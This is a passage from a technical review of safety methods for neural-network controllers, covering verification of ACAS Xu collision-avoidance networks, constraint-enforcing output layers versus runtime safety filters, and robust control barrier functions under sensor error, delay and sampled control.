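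Păsăreanu and colleagues used Reluplex to look for larger regions with a consistent advisory. They ran a network on 2.7 million inputs, grouped nearby inputs with the same correct advisory, and checked whether the network issued that advisory throughout the region around each group. They proved this for 125 regions. In another 52, they could only rule out particular wrong advisories. They also found inputs where the network advised a strong right turn although the correct advisory was "clear of conflict".

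Newer verifiers still trade off scaling well against always reaching an answer, according to a comparison that Christensen and colleagues cite. They also say that formal verification has proved selected properties of these networks, but not that a network agrees with the table at every grid point. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

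### Why these properties do not amount to collision avoidance

All ten properties are open-loop, meaning that they concern one output for one input. Property 3 comes closest to a safety rule, but it applies only when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead, and both aircraft are flying towards each other at 960 feet per second or more. They are then less than a second from meeting, and in that time a strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises. The property also permits a turn in either direction.

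To avoid a collision, the networks must issue a suitable series of advisories well in advance. Each advisory affects the positions of the aircraft a second later and determines which of the 45 networks chooses the next advisory. A proof that the networks prevent collisions must cover this loop for every possible encounter, starting when the intruder comes into range.

### Unsafe encounters under favourable assumptions

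Bak and Tran attempted such a proof in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They assumed perfect sensors, constant speeds, an intruder that flies in a straight line, and an ownship that follows every advisory immediately and exactly. Real encounters are harder, but a system should at least be safe under these conditions. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range. It is unsafe if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

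Bak and Tran's method rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the network. The network can therefore receive only a finite number of inputs, and a computer can run it on each input required for the analysis instead of reasoning about its neurons. They started with grid steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees.

They then worked backwards from the near collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, the computer calculated which states could have led to it one second earlier and kept those in which the networks would have issued the necessary advisory. It repeated this until either no earlier states remained, which meant the group was unreachable, or it reached a state beyond the system's range, which completed a path from a normal start to a near collision.

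Such a path might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed it with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft stayed apart in the replay, they halved one of the grid steps and searched again. They proved that this procedure eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a near collision in the original one.

The search usually found a near collision in the original system in under a minute. In one encounter, the slow-flying ownship turned as soon as the intruder came into range, but the two still came too close. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help. However, a slow ownship can sometimes avoid a near collision even at the existing range. In a head-on encounter at the most unequal speeds, 100 and 1,200 feet per second, the aircraft would come within 500 feet about 46 seconds after the intruder enters the range. By then, a strong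 turn of 30 seconds could have taken the ownship about 1,900 feet to the side.

In another, more worrying encounter, the intruder was approaching from behind, and the ownship was already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks commanded a turn back into it. Without the system, there would have been no near collision. Developers often judge such systems by how much they reduce the total number of near collisions in simulation, so a system can score well while causing some new ones.

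In a third encounter, the advisory switched from a weak left to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment, the intruder's bearing passed directly behind the ownship, where its numerical value in the network's input jumps from −π to π even though the real situation barely changes. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

They did prove the rounded system safe for a narrower range of speeds, with the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at any speed up to 1,200. Checking the 3.7 million cases took 32 minutes. For ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, and the search found a near collision in the original system at 964 feet per second. The proof covers only the rounded system, so an aircraft that relies on it must also round its measurements in flight.

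Random simulation is much less likely to find such encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations, the same number an earlier evaluation of the networks used. With both aircraft at the same altitude, about one encounter in 88,000 was unsafe. When the aircraft were still losing vertical separation, about one in 21 million was unsafe, so most batches contained none. The fastest ownship in any unsafe simulation at equal altitude flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found an unsafe case at 882 feet per second.

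### Proofs for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) gave earlier proofs for two simpler systems, VerticalCAS, which advises a pilot to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS, which advises turns. Both are open-source research systems inspired by early versions of ACAS Xu and of ACAS Xa, which is for large manned aircraft. According to Christensen and colleagues, the standardised systems have up to 10,000 times as many states as these two.

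Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible encounters into small cells and used a verifier called ReluVal to find every advisory that the networks might issue somewhere in each cell. They then worked forwards in time, assuming that any of these advisories was possible anywhere in that cell, and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach a second later. If the set of reachable cells stops changing and never includes a near collision, the system is safe for all future time, as long as the aircraft move as assumed.

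For VerticalCAS, the researchers assumed an intruder in level flight. When the aircraft lost horizontal separation, they were at least 390 feet apart vertically, compared with the required 100 feet. The proof held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s², but failed at 6 ft/s². It also failed when the pilot's response was delayed by three seconds. If the pilot was still following an old advisory to climb, for example, the system could repeatedly reverse its advice. Adding a rule against repeated reversals restored the proof.

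HorizontalCAS was harder to verify. With the ownship at 200 feet per second, the intruder at 185 and exact turn rates, the aircraft always stayed at least 1,046 feet apart, but even slightly relaxing the turn rates made the proof fail. Julian and Kochenderfer then made the system alert more readily and retrained its networks, and the proof held with turn-rate deviations of 0.2 degrees per second. They could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed. That does not mean the system was unsafe, because the method includes some movements that no aircraft could make. Bak and Tran's near collisions, by contrast, occur in actual runs of the original networks.

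The two studies had opposite results mainly because they covered different speed ranges. When Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, they proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe as well. This took about a minute on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or at most about 2 processor-hours. ReluVal took 227 processor-hours for HorizontalCAS, whose networks are smaller. But the ReluVal result covers unrounded inputs, so it applies without an extra rounding step in flight.

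### An output layer on the same networks

The May 2025 version of HardNet proposes an output layer as an alternative to repeated training and verification. Min and Azizan write properties 1, 5, 6, 9 and 10 as constraints on the five scores, but they give no results for this case, and a later version of the paper leaves it out.

They chose these five because the scores each one permits form a convex set. The other properties include an "or". Property 3, for example, requires at least one turn to score lower than "clear of conflict". Suppose "clear of conflict" scores 5 and both strong turns score above 8. The two weak turns may then score 4 and 8, or 8 and 4. But averaging these two permitted outputs gives both weak turns a score of 6, so "clear of conflict" has the lowest score and becomes the best advisory. A layer for convex sets therefore cannot enforce the two properties that rule out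 "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead.

The constraints as printed also omit some of the original conditions. Katz and colleagues' property 6 excludes intruders within about 40 degrees of straight ahead and covers only nearly opposite headings. Min and Azizan's version requires "clear of conflict" for any intruder between 12,000 and 62,000 feet away, whatever its direction or heading. Two aircraft heading straight at each other, each flying at 1,200 feet per second, are five seconds apart at 12,000 feet, and the layer would prevent the network from advising a turn. The layer enforces this mistake without warning, whereas a verifier would probably have exposed it, because a network that correctly advised a turn would have violated the property.

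Ties are also a problem, because HardNet-Aff moves a violated constraint exactly to its limit. Suppose property 5 requires "strong right" to have the lowest score, and the network outputs the following scores.

| Advisory | Raw score | After the layer | After the layer, with a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 10 | 9.8 | 9.78 |
| Weak left | 12 | 11.8 | 11.78 |
| Weak right | 8 | 8.8 | 8.88 |
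| Strong left | 14 | 13.8 | 13.78 |
| Strong right | 9 | 8.8 | 8.78 |

Without a margin, "strong right" and "weak right" tie for the lowest score. The constraint still holds, because it only requires that no other score be lower than that of "strong right". But software that picks the first of the lowest scores in the list would advise a weak right turn. Requiring the score for "strong right" to be lower than the others by at least 0.1 prevents the tie. The margin has to be larger than any rounding error.

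Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, built a layer that enforces rules about the order of the scores and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks. The rules can contain "or", so the layer covers nine of the ten properties, all except property 1, which limits the value of a score. When the scores break a rule, the layer reorders them, keeping the network's preferred advisory if any permitted order allows it. If the rules contradict each other for some input, the layer reports this instead of returning an order. The method assumes that no two scores are equal, so ties need a separate rule. Across three benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, the layer added 0.26 to 0.82 milliseconds per evaluation, and this time does not depend on the network's size.

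### Retraining and rechecking

Retraining a network means verifying it again, because the old proof applied to the old weights. The Reluplex results in the table took about 244 hours in total, not counting property 7. Leino and colleagues point out that repeated training and verification may never produce a network that passes. If a layer enforces the rules on the network's outputs, they still hold after any retraining.

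However, Bak and Tran's near collisions result from sequences of advisories, and none of the ten properties restricts a sequence. To prevent near collisions, a layer would have to determine, from the aircraft's current state, which advisories keep it in a control invariant set. Closed-loop verification can prove that a particular network is safe without finding such a set, because it follows the advisories that network issues.

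Christensen and colleagues study another kind of correction, called a safety net. It pairs a network with a small table that stores the correct advisory for each grid point where the network gives the wrong one. The system uses the stored advisory if there is one and the network's otherwise, so it matches the original table at every grid point. On HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the best networks were right at 97% or more of the grid points. The safety nets were almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for HorizontalCAS and more than 10 times smaller for VerticalCAS. After retraining, an engineer only has to run the new network on every grid point and store corrections for its errors. But the safety net also reproduces any unsafe advisory in the original table, and it is not guaranteed to match the table between grid points.

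Bak and Tran's procedure only needs to run the network, whatever its size or layer types, so it could also check a network with a corrective output layer or safety net attached. The added component would enforce the written rules after every retraining. The closed-loop check, which took 32 minutes for the fast ownship, would look for near collisions that those rules fail to prevent.

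## Simulations that compare constraints built in with constraints added later

An output layer and a runtime filter can make the same correction to a command, but the layer is also present during training, so the network can adapt to it. In several simulations, controllers trained with the layer performed better on the control objective. Most of these simulations also changed something else, such as the safe set or the controller that the filter corrects, so the benefit of training with the layer is hard to isolate.

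### How the correction affects learning

Suppose two motors turn the same shaft and should together deliver 4 units of torque, but the first motor is hot and may deliver at most 1. A network trained without this limit might split the load evenly and output (2, 2). A filter added after training reduces this to (1, 2), so the shaft receives only 3 units. If the network is trained further with the same correction as its output layer, the loss includes the 1-unit shortfall, so training raises the second output until the corrected pair is (1, 3).

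The layer changes the gradient as well as the output. When the raw output breaks a single limit a·y ≤ b, the layer multiplies the gradient by

I − aaᵀ/‖a‖².

This removes the part of the gradient that points across the limit and keeps the part that runs along it. Here a = (1, 0), so training can still adjust the second motor's output but not the first's, which stays at a raw value of 2. If an engineer then removed the layer, the motors would receive (2, 3), which breaks the limit and delivers 5 units, so the network alone has got worse even though the combined system has improved.

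In control, the effect also builds up over time. A network trained without obstacles may drive a robot straight at its goal, and a filter added later will stop the robot in front of any obstacle in its path. If the filter is present during training, a robot that gets stuck scores badly, so training changes the earlier commands that led it there.

Training with the constraint layer can help much less when the network only has to imitate a target command and the loss is the squared distance from it. The best permitted output is then the permitted command nearest to the target. If the network imitates the target perfectly, a filter added after training that picks the nearest permitted command already produces this output. Training with the layer can help only if the network imitates imperfectly, for example because it is small.

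### The HardNet unicycle

Min and Azizan tested HardNet-Aff on the unicycle robot, with a cost that depends on the whole trajectory. With position (p, q), heading θ, speed v and turning rate w, the equations of motion are

ṗ = v cos θ, q̇ = v sin θ, θ̇ = w, v̇ = a₁, ẇ = a₂,

where the commands a₁ and a₂ are the linear and angular accelerations. The robot starts at rest about 3.75 units from the origin and has to approach it while avoiding two elliptical obstacles. Each obstacle contributes one higher-order barrier condition. A run lasts 50 steps of 0.02 seconds, or one second, and its cost is the sum over all steps of

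0.02 × [100(p² + q²) + 0.1(v² + w²) + 0.1(a₁² + a₂²)].

A robot that never moved would score about 1,400.

All the controllers build on a nominal controller designed without considering the obstacles. The runtime filter solves a quadratic program at each step to find the permitted command nearest to the nominal one. In the other methods, a network adds its output to the nominal command, and training minimises the cost of simulated runs from 1,000 random starting points. The table gives averages over five repetitions, with violations totalled over each run.

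| Controller | Cost | Largest violation | Mean violation | Test time | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal controller with filter | 948.32 | 0 | 0 | 579 ms | none |
| Plain network | 421.92 | 157.62 | 118.92 | 0.23 ms | 256 min |
| Network with penalties | 480.10 | 6.92 | 3.95 | 0.22 ms | 255 min |
| DC3 | 480.21 | 6.86 | 3.88 | 15.7 ms | 638 min |
| HardNet-Aff | 518.85 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 ms | 370 min |

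HardNet-Aff's cost is 45% below the filter's, and neither violates a constraint. But the filter corrected a controller not trained to minimise this cost, while HardNet-Aff had six hours of training, so some of the reduction must come from training itself. The comparison omits the plain network, which reached a cost of 422, with the same correction added after training. If that combination had a cost close to HardNet-Aff's 519, training with the layer would have contributed little.

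The table shows violations of the barrier condition, which is stricter than avoiding a collision. In the example run that Min and Azizan plot, the network with penalties and DC3 both appear to avoid the obstacles at a lower cost than HardNet-Aff. On average, their costs were about 7% lower. Part of HardNet-Aff's extra cost may therefore come from a cautious barrier, and a better barrier might reduce it.

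The test also has no acceleration limits. To reach an average cost of 519, the robot must at times accelerate at more than 15 units per second squared, even if it drives straight at the origin. If a unit is a metre, that is over one and a half times the acceleration of gravity, far beyond what most wheeled robots can reach. HardNet-Aff could not have enforced acceleration limits too, because the two obstacles already use both of its constraint rows.

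### Networks that imitate a given controller

Chung and Kousik compared ShardNet with a repair method, which changes the weights of a trained network until it satisfies the constraints. The test system was a double integrator with position x₁ and velocity x₂. The network had one hidden layer of three neurons and had to imitate the rule u = −2x₁ − x₂ while keeping the next state inside a control invariant set made of two polyhedra.

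After ordinary training, the network matched the rule almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.000008, but many of its commands took the system out of the set. Repairing the network removed these violations but raised the error to 0.8. ShardNet satisfied the constraints from the start and reached an error of 0.3. Repair has to balance accuracy and safety by adjusting the same weights, and it may fail to find a safe network at all.

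This is good evidence for enforcing the constraints with a layer rather than by adjusting the weights. It does not show that training with the layer works better than adding a filter later, because the task was pure imitation. The ordinary network already matched the target almost exactly, so a filter that changed each of its commands to the nearest permitted one would have given practically the lowest error that any safe controller, including ShardNet, could achieve.

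Chung and Kousik's tests on learned safe sets, in which ShardNet had no failures on the verified sets, included no filter either.

Zhao and colleagues compared a built-in layer with a filter. In their simplest system, a point moves in a plane with three obstacles, and the controller commands its velocity, which can be at most 1 in each direction. A nominal controller steers the point straight toward the goal. The networks learn to imitate this controller, while CAffNet or CAffNet-Lite enforces the barrier conditions and speed limits. The filters solve a quadratic program, either with a fixed barrier constant or with an "optimal-decay" version that can relax the constant at each step.

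| Controller | Barrier constant | Cost | Commands that break a limit | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.1 | 1,095 | 0% | 14.5 s |
| Optimal-decay filter | starts from 0.1 | 574 | 0% | 13.3 s |
| Filter | 10 | 379 | 0% | 13.6 s |
| Optimal-decay filter | starts from 10 | 379 | 0% | 14.0 s |
| HardNet-Aff | learned | 502,000 | 3.0% | 7.0 s |
| CAffNet-Lite | learned | 226 | 0% | 11.3 s |

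CAffNet-Lite's cost was 40% lower than the best filter's, but it varied widely across the five training runs (standard deviation 95). HardNet-Aff performed poorly because the problem has more constraints than its formula can handle.

The filter minimises the same distance from the nominal command that the cost measures, so no controller can achieve a lower cost at a given state with the same limits. CAffNet-Lite's advantage must therefore come from different limits or from reaching different states. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the learned barrier constant, which permits less cautious commands. Raising the constant from 0.1 to 10 helped the filter even more, reducing its cost from 1,095 to 379.

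They also ran the networks with the fixed constants. At 0.1, only the optimal-decay filter reached the goal. The networks with built-in constraints and the ordinary filter both failed, as expected, because a constant of 0.1 per second lets the margin to a limit shrink by at most 63% during the 10-second test, whatever the controller does. At 10, every method reached the goal. So in this experiment, choosing the barrier constant well mattered more than building the constraint into the network.

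One example does suggest a benefit from training with the constraint built in. A network trained with penalties drove into a gap between two obstacles and got stuck, because a filter added after training intervened too late. CAffNet avoided the gap. Zhao and colleagues say that networks with an added filter got stuck more often than CAffNet, but give no figures.

The aircraft test compares only the two versions of CAffNet and includes no filter. The aircraft model has seven state variables and takes acceleration, roll rate and pitch rate as commands. Both versions learned to imitate a controller that steers around geofences (boundaries of forbidden airspace), and both satisfied every constraint.

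PoSafeNet, by Wong and colleagues, also learns by imitation, from a controller that need not be safe. Training adjusts one barrier constant per constraint along with the network's weights. They tested it on navigation past obstacles, a robot arm and driving from camera images, and report that it was more robust and found permitted commands more reliably than layers that solve a quadratic program. Those layers are also present during training, so the results show the value of ranking the constraints and correcting for them in sequence, but not how a filter added after training would have performed.

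### PS2-RL and a test with the layer removed

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) came closest to a direct test. It presents PS2-RL, which uses the backup-set method inside an output layer. Reinforcement learning first trains a backup network to bring the system quickly and safely into the backup set, where a conventional linear controller takes over. The engineer has to prove only that this linear controller keeps the system in the backup set. The backup network needs no proof, because the layer checks its manoeuvre by simulation at every step.

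A second network then learns the actual task with the layer in place. Yun and colleagues prove that the result is safe for any weights, provided the system starts in a state from which the backup manoeuvre works and the equations of motion are exact. The proof also covers a network that has never trained with the layer.

The method was tested on two simulated tasks. In the first, a unicycle robot follows a path that swings 2.5 metres to either side in a lane that extends only 1.8 metres from the centre. In the second, a quadrotor with ten state variables flies a vertical loop and a full flip in about two seconds. The top of the loop is at 3.5 metres, but the ceiling is at 3 metres. The reward depends only on how well the vehicle follows the path and how strong the commands are, so it encourages the vehicle to move towards the forbidden region.

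The comparison includes networks trained with small and large penalties, and two methods with a runtime filter. Model predictive shielding trains the network without a filter, but in use it switches to a recovery controller whenever the network's command would make recovery impossible. The other method, from *CBF-RL* (2025), applies a barrier filter in both training and use, and adds a reward term that discourages commands the filter would have to change. Yun and colleagues trained ten policies with each method and tested each policy on 1,000 runs.

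| Method | Correction present in training | Lane: sideways error | Lane: safe runs | Loop: position error | Loop: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small penalty | no | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| Large penalty | no | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Model predictive shielding | no | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| Barrier filter with reward term | yes | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
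| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | yes | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | yes | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

PS2-RL with a learned backup had the lowest errors among the methods that were always safe. The barrier filter was also present in training but had the largest errors on both tasks, so the table does not show a general advantage for having the correction in training. Yun and colleagues blame the barriers they had to use. On the lane task, the barrier was needlessly restrictive. On the loop, its condition contained only the thrust, so the filter could not use the turning rates to stay below the ceiling.

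The two versions of PS2-RL differ only in the backup controller, which is either hand-designed or learned. The learned controller reduced the position error on the loop by 56% because it could recover from more states. Near the ceiling, it recovered from 69% of the sampled states, compared with 36% for the hand-designed controller. On the lane task, with a longer horizon of three seconds, the set it produced covered 98% of the largest control invariant set at the one speed tested.

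To isolate the layer's role in training, Yun and colleagues tested the quadrotor policy that tracked best with the layer switched off. They also added the same layer, without further training, to the ordinary tracking network that the policy's training had started from.

| Policy | Safe runs | Position error | Velocity error | Attitude error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and used with the layer | 100% | 0.50 m | 0.63 m/s | 0.26 rad |
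| Trained without the layer, used with it | 100% | 0.91 m | 1.12 m/s | 0.45 rad |
| Trained with the layer, used without it | 0% | 0.84 m | 2.11 m/s | 0.85 rad |

Adding the layer after training was enough for safety, as the proof implies, but training with it reduced the tracking errors by 41–45%. This is the strongest evidence here that training with the correction improves performance, since both policies use the same correction and backup controller.

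Two features of the test probably exaggerate the effect. Yun and colleagues chose the best of ten training runs. The typical run had errors of 0.59 m, 0.78 m/s and 0.42 rad, which are 35%, 30% and only 6% below those of the network with the layer added later. The policy trained with the layer also had 1.5 million extra training steps. A fairer comparison would train the ordinary network for the same number of extra steps without the layer, then add the layer. Extra practice at a loop that the layer blocks might not help much, but the experiment did not test this.

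The layer is fast enough for the quadrotor, which needs a command every 20 milliseconds. Each command took 0.62 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Adding two walls alongside the ceiling raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312 and the time per command to 0.82 milliseconds. All the runs remained safe, though the position error rose to 0.74 m. Training the quadrotor policy took almost 13 hours.

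### Whether the network comes to depend on the correction

Without its layer, the PS2-RL policy crossed the ceiling in every run, by 0.49 metres on average, which is almost exactly how far the reference loop extends above the ceiling. The policy also tracked the loop worse than with the layer. Like the network with the two motors, it had learned commands that worked well only after correction.

*CBF-RL* reports a similar test in over 1,000 random environments. A network trained only with a filter reached its goal when the filter was active, but did markedly worse without it. A network trained with both the filter and the additional reward term still reached the goal without the filter, and it also performed best under disturbances to the equations of motion.

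The reward term helps because it depends on the raw command. With the filter alone, all raw commands that lead to the same corrected command receive the same reward, so training does not favor the safe one. In the motor example, a small penalty for exceeding the limit would lower the first raw output from 2 to 1, and the network would then output (1, 3) without correction. Such a penalty is a soft constraint, so the filter is still needed to guarantee that the output stays within the limit.

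Some networks come to need fewer corrections even without such a term. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a network chooses the curvature of a drifting car's path. Early in training, the safety filter changed the network's output heavily, and large sideways errors still cut many runs short. Later the network produced smoother paths, and the filter intervened less. The network also learned faster and received more reward than one trained without the filter.

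The result probably differs from that of PS2-RL because the tasks differ. A drifting car that follows its path well is usually also safe, so the reward favours safe commands, whereas the quadrotor's reward favours flying through the ceiling. The quadrotor's training also started from a network that had already learned the full loop. In the motor example, starting from (0, 0) with the layer in place would have stopped the first output from growing once it reached about 1, and the network would have been nearly safe without the layer.

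A network's dependence on its filter need not be a problem if the filter always runs. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same filter in training and in operation, so that the network learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. It studies a competitive game between robots, where an opponent may be able to exploit a policy that the filter keeps overriding. *FAITH* (2026) also deploys the network and filter together, and deliberately leaves safety out of the task reward. But both use learned filters, so their safety depends on how accurate the filter is.

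A filter can also be part of training without any gradient passing through it. The simulator applies the corrected command, and reinforcement learning treats the filter as part of the environment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, with enough training, a network trained this way can perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. This weakens the case for a differentiable layer in reinforcement learning, though the theorem does not cover how long training takes. PS2-RL does use the gradient, but its comparison with the barrier filter does not isolate the benefit, because the two methods also had different safe sets.

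A network's dependence on a built-in constraint makes that constraint harder to change later. If engineers cooled the first motor better and raised its limit from 1 to 2, the network with raw outputs (2, 3) would deliver 5 units instead of 4. Every command would still be within the limits, but performance would suffer until they retrained the network. A filter added to an independently trained network avoids this problem, because relaxing the limit only brings the output closer to what the network learned to do.

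### Small systems with exact models

The systems in these experiments have two to ten state variables, and the layer uses the same equations as the simulator. Zero violations under these conditions are weak evidence of how a controller would perform with a noisy sensor or an inaccurate model.

Counting safe runs cannot replace a proof of safety. In the lane task, the networks trained with a large penalty were safe in all 10,000 runs, the same result as PS2-RL. For a single policy, 1,000 safe runs show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of runs under the same conditions are unsafe. PS2-RL also has a proof that rules out unsafe runs under its assumptions, which the penalised networks lack.

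The simulations are more informative about performance, which no theorem covers. But the size of any benefit from training with the correction depends heavily on how often the correction is active. In PS2-RL's lane task, the reference path is outside the lane about half the time, and about a quarter of the quadrotor's loop is above the ceiling, so a network that ignored these limits would need frequent correction. An aircraft that avoids terrain may go many flights without needing a correction, so a network trained without it would rarely perform differently from one trained with it.

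For such an aircraft, training the network separately and then adding a filter is simpler and may be good enough. Training with the correction is more promising for vehicles that often operate at their limits, such as racing drones, and for tasks where a late correction leaves the vehicle stuck.

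## What happens when sensors or models are wrong

Controllers in simulation are usually given their exact state and equations of motion, but real ones are not. The proof that a barrier condition keeps an aircraft safe assumes that the controller has the true state, the model of the motion is right, the actuators carry out each command immediately, and the condition holds between control steps as well as at them. An output layer or filter cannot enforce any of these assumptions.

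### How a measurement error makes a permitted command unsafe

Suppose the sinking aircraft's altimeter reads 5 m too high. At an indicated 50 m and a sink speed of 20 m/s, the barrier permits an upward acceleration as low as 2.5 m/s². The true height is 45 m, where the barrier would require at least 3.75 m/s². If the controller keeps using the weakest permitted command and the error stays the same, the altimeter will show the aircraft levelling off just above the floor when it is actually more than 4 m below it.

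A speed error can do more damage, because the height needed to stop sinking grows with the square of the speed. If the aircraft is at 50 m but sinking at 22 m/s instead of the indicated 20, a full pull-up takes 48.4 m of height. The true margin is 1.6 m instead of 10, and the aircraft needs an upward acceleration of 4.6 m/s².

A robust margin tightens the condition to allow for such errors. The most direct way is to require a command that is safe for every state consistent with the estimate. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced this idea for controllers that estimate their state with learned perception. If the height may be wrong by 5 m and the speed by 2 m/s, the worst case at an indicated 60 m and 20 m/s is 55 m and 22 m/s. The aircraft must then pull up at 3.5 m/s² or more, although the condition without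 the margin would permit any command. At an indicated 20 m/s, the aircraft needs at least 53.4 m of indicated height, compared with 40 m with perfect sensors.

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, use a margin that does not require the size of the error in advance. They treat an error in the state as an error in the command. At the moment described above, for example, the altimeter error has the same effect as an actuator that delivers 1.25 m/s² too little. Their condition is

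ḣ ≥ −αh + γ₁y + γ₂y²,

where *y* is the size of ∇h(x)·g(x), which measures how strongly the command affects *h*. For the aircraft, y = v/a, or 4 seconds at 20 m/s. With γ₁ = 0.5 and γ₂ = 0.05, the required acceleration at 50 m rises from 2.5 to 3.2 m/s². Command errors of up to γ₁, here 0.5 m/s², then leave the original set safe. With a larger error *e*, the margin *h* can fall below zero, but by no more than (e − γ₁)²/(4γ₂α). For an error of 1 m/s² and α = 1 per second, that is 1.25 m.

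This method always works if the actuators have no limits. But the aircraft at 40 m would need an acceleration of 5.7 m/s² and can produce only 5 m/s².

### Choosing a robust margin

Obstacles make it harder to find one command that is safe for every possible state. If a drone is heading for a pole and its sideways position is uncertain, it may need to steer left in some of the possible states and right in others. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) proposes taking the worst case only for the part of the condition that the command cannot change, and using the estimated state to decide which way to steer. This can still permit an unsafe command, but a quick check afterwards can often prove that the chosen command is safe. Rober, Jia and How also trained a network to supply the margin, which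 is faster and less cautious but has no guarantee.

They tested these filters on a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables, in 1,000 runs past an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m. The table gives the results for an error setting of 0.3, which in their simpler planar test meant position errors of up to 0.3 m. The fixed margins use Nanayakkara and colleagues' formula, with both constants set to 0.2 or both set to 1.

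| Filter | Unsafe runs | Runs that timed out | Time to goal | Computing time per command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| Fixed margin, constants 0.2 | 15.5% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.51 ms |
| Fixed margin, constants 1 | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
| Safe for every possible state | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case without steering | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
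| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

The learned margin added only 0.06 seconds to the flight. A designer can easily choose a fixed margin that is too small. Both fixed margins here were too small, even though they had prevented every collision at an error setting of 0.1.

Rober and colleagues also tested the learned margin on a four-legged robot that underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and they added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot hit an obstacle in three of ten trials with the ordinary filter and in none of ten with the learned margin. If the two filters were equally safe, a difference this large favouring the learned margin would still occur about one time in ten.

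### Keeping a permitted command available

A tighter condition can leave the controller with no permitted command even when the aircraft is safe. Suppose the true state is 50 m and 20 m/s, but the instruments show 45 m and 22 m/s. The worst state consistent with this reading is 40 m and 24 m/s, from which even a full pull-up fails.

*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) combined robust margins with the backup-set method and tested the result on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) points out that this work did not consider how errors in the state estimate affect the predicted backup manoeuvre, or whether a permitted command always exists.

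Van Wijk and colleagues' method simulates the backup manoeuvre from the estimated state and surrounds the trajectory with a tube wide enough to contain the true one. The whole tube must satisfy the constraints and end inside the backup set. If the aircraft's instruments show a height of 60 m and a descent speed of 20 m/s, the simulated pull-up ends level at 20 m after 4 seconds. A height error of 5 m and a speed error of 2 m/s can add up to 13 m by then, so the aircraft may be at 7 m and still sinking at 2 m/s. The backup controller must also be able to keep the aircraft in the backup set using only the estimated state. Van Wijk and colleagues prove that if it can, a safe command within the actuator limits always exists.

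In a simulation of a rotating spacecraft, the ordinary backup method exceeded the permitted rotation rate, while the robust version stayed within it. The proof requires a known bound on the estimation error, and the bound for the spacecraft was assumed. For general non-linear systems, the tube can also widen too quickly to be practical.

### Wrong models, delays and control steps

A robust margin for sensor error does not correct a wrong model. If ice limits the aircraft's strongest pull-up to 4 m/s², the aircraft needs 50 m to stop a descent of 20 m/s. At 45 m above the floor, a barrier built for 5 m/s² still shows a margin of 5 m, although the aircraft can no longer stop in time. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) addresses a related case, in which conditions change after engineers have validated a learned barrier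 in one environment. Its method repairs the barrier without changing the controller.

Delays also use up the margin. If the pull-up starts half a second late, the aircraft sinks another 10 m, its entire margin at 50 m. A designer can include a known delay in the model. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) studies delays that the model omits, but only for linear systems.

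Even with a perfect model and no delay, the condition can fail between control steps. Suppose α is 2 per second and the aircraft updates its command once a second. At 50 m and 20 m/s, the condition permits a command of zero. One second later the aircraft is at 30 m, and no command can stop it in time.

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive conditions that cover the whole step. One of them is

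ḣ ≥ −(γ/T)h + ½Tη,

where T is the length of the step, γ is at most 1, and η bounds how fast ḣ can decrease while the controller holds its command. For the sinking aircraft, ḣ never decreases under a fixed command, so η is zero and α simply must not exceed 1/T. With one-second steps, α can be at most 1. With 50 commands a second, it can be as high as 50.

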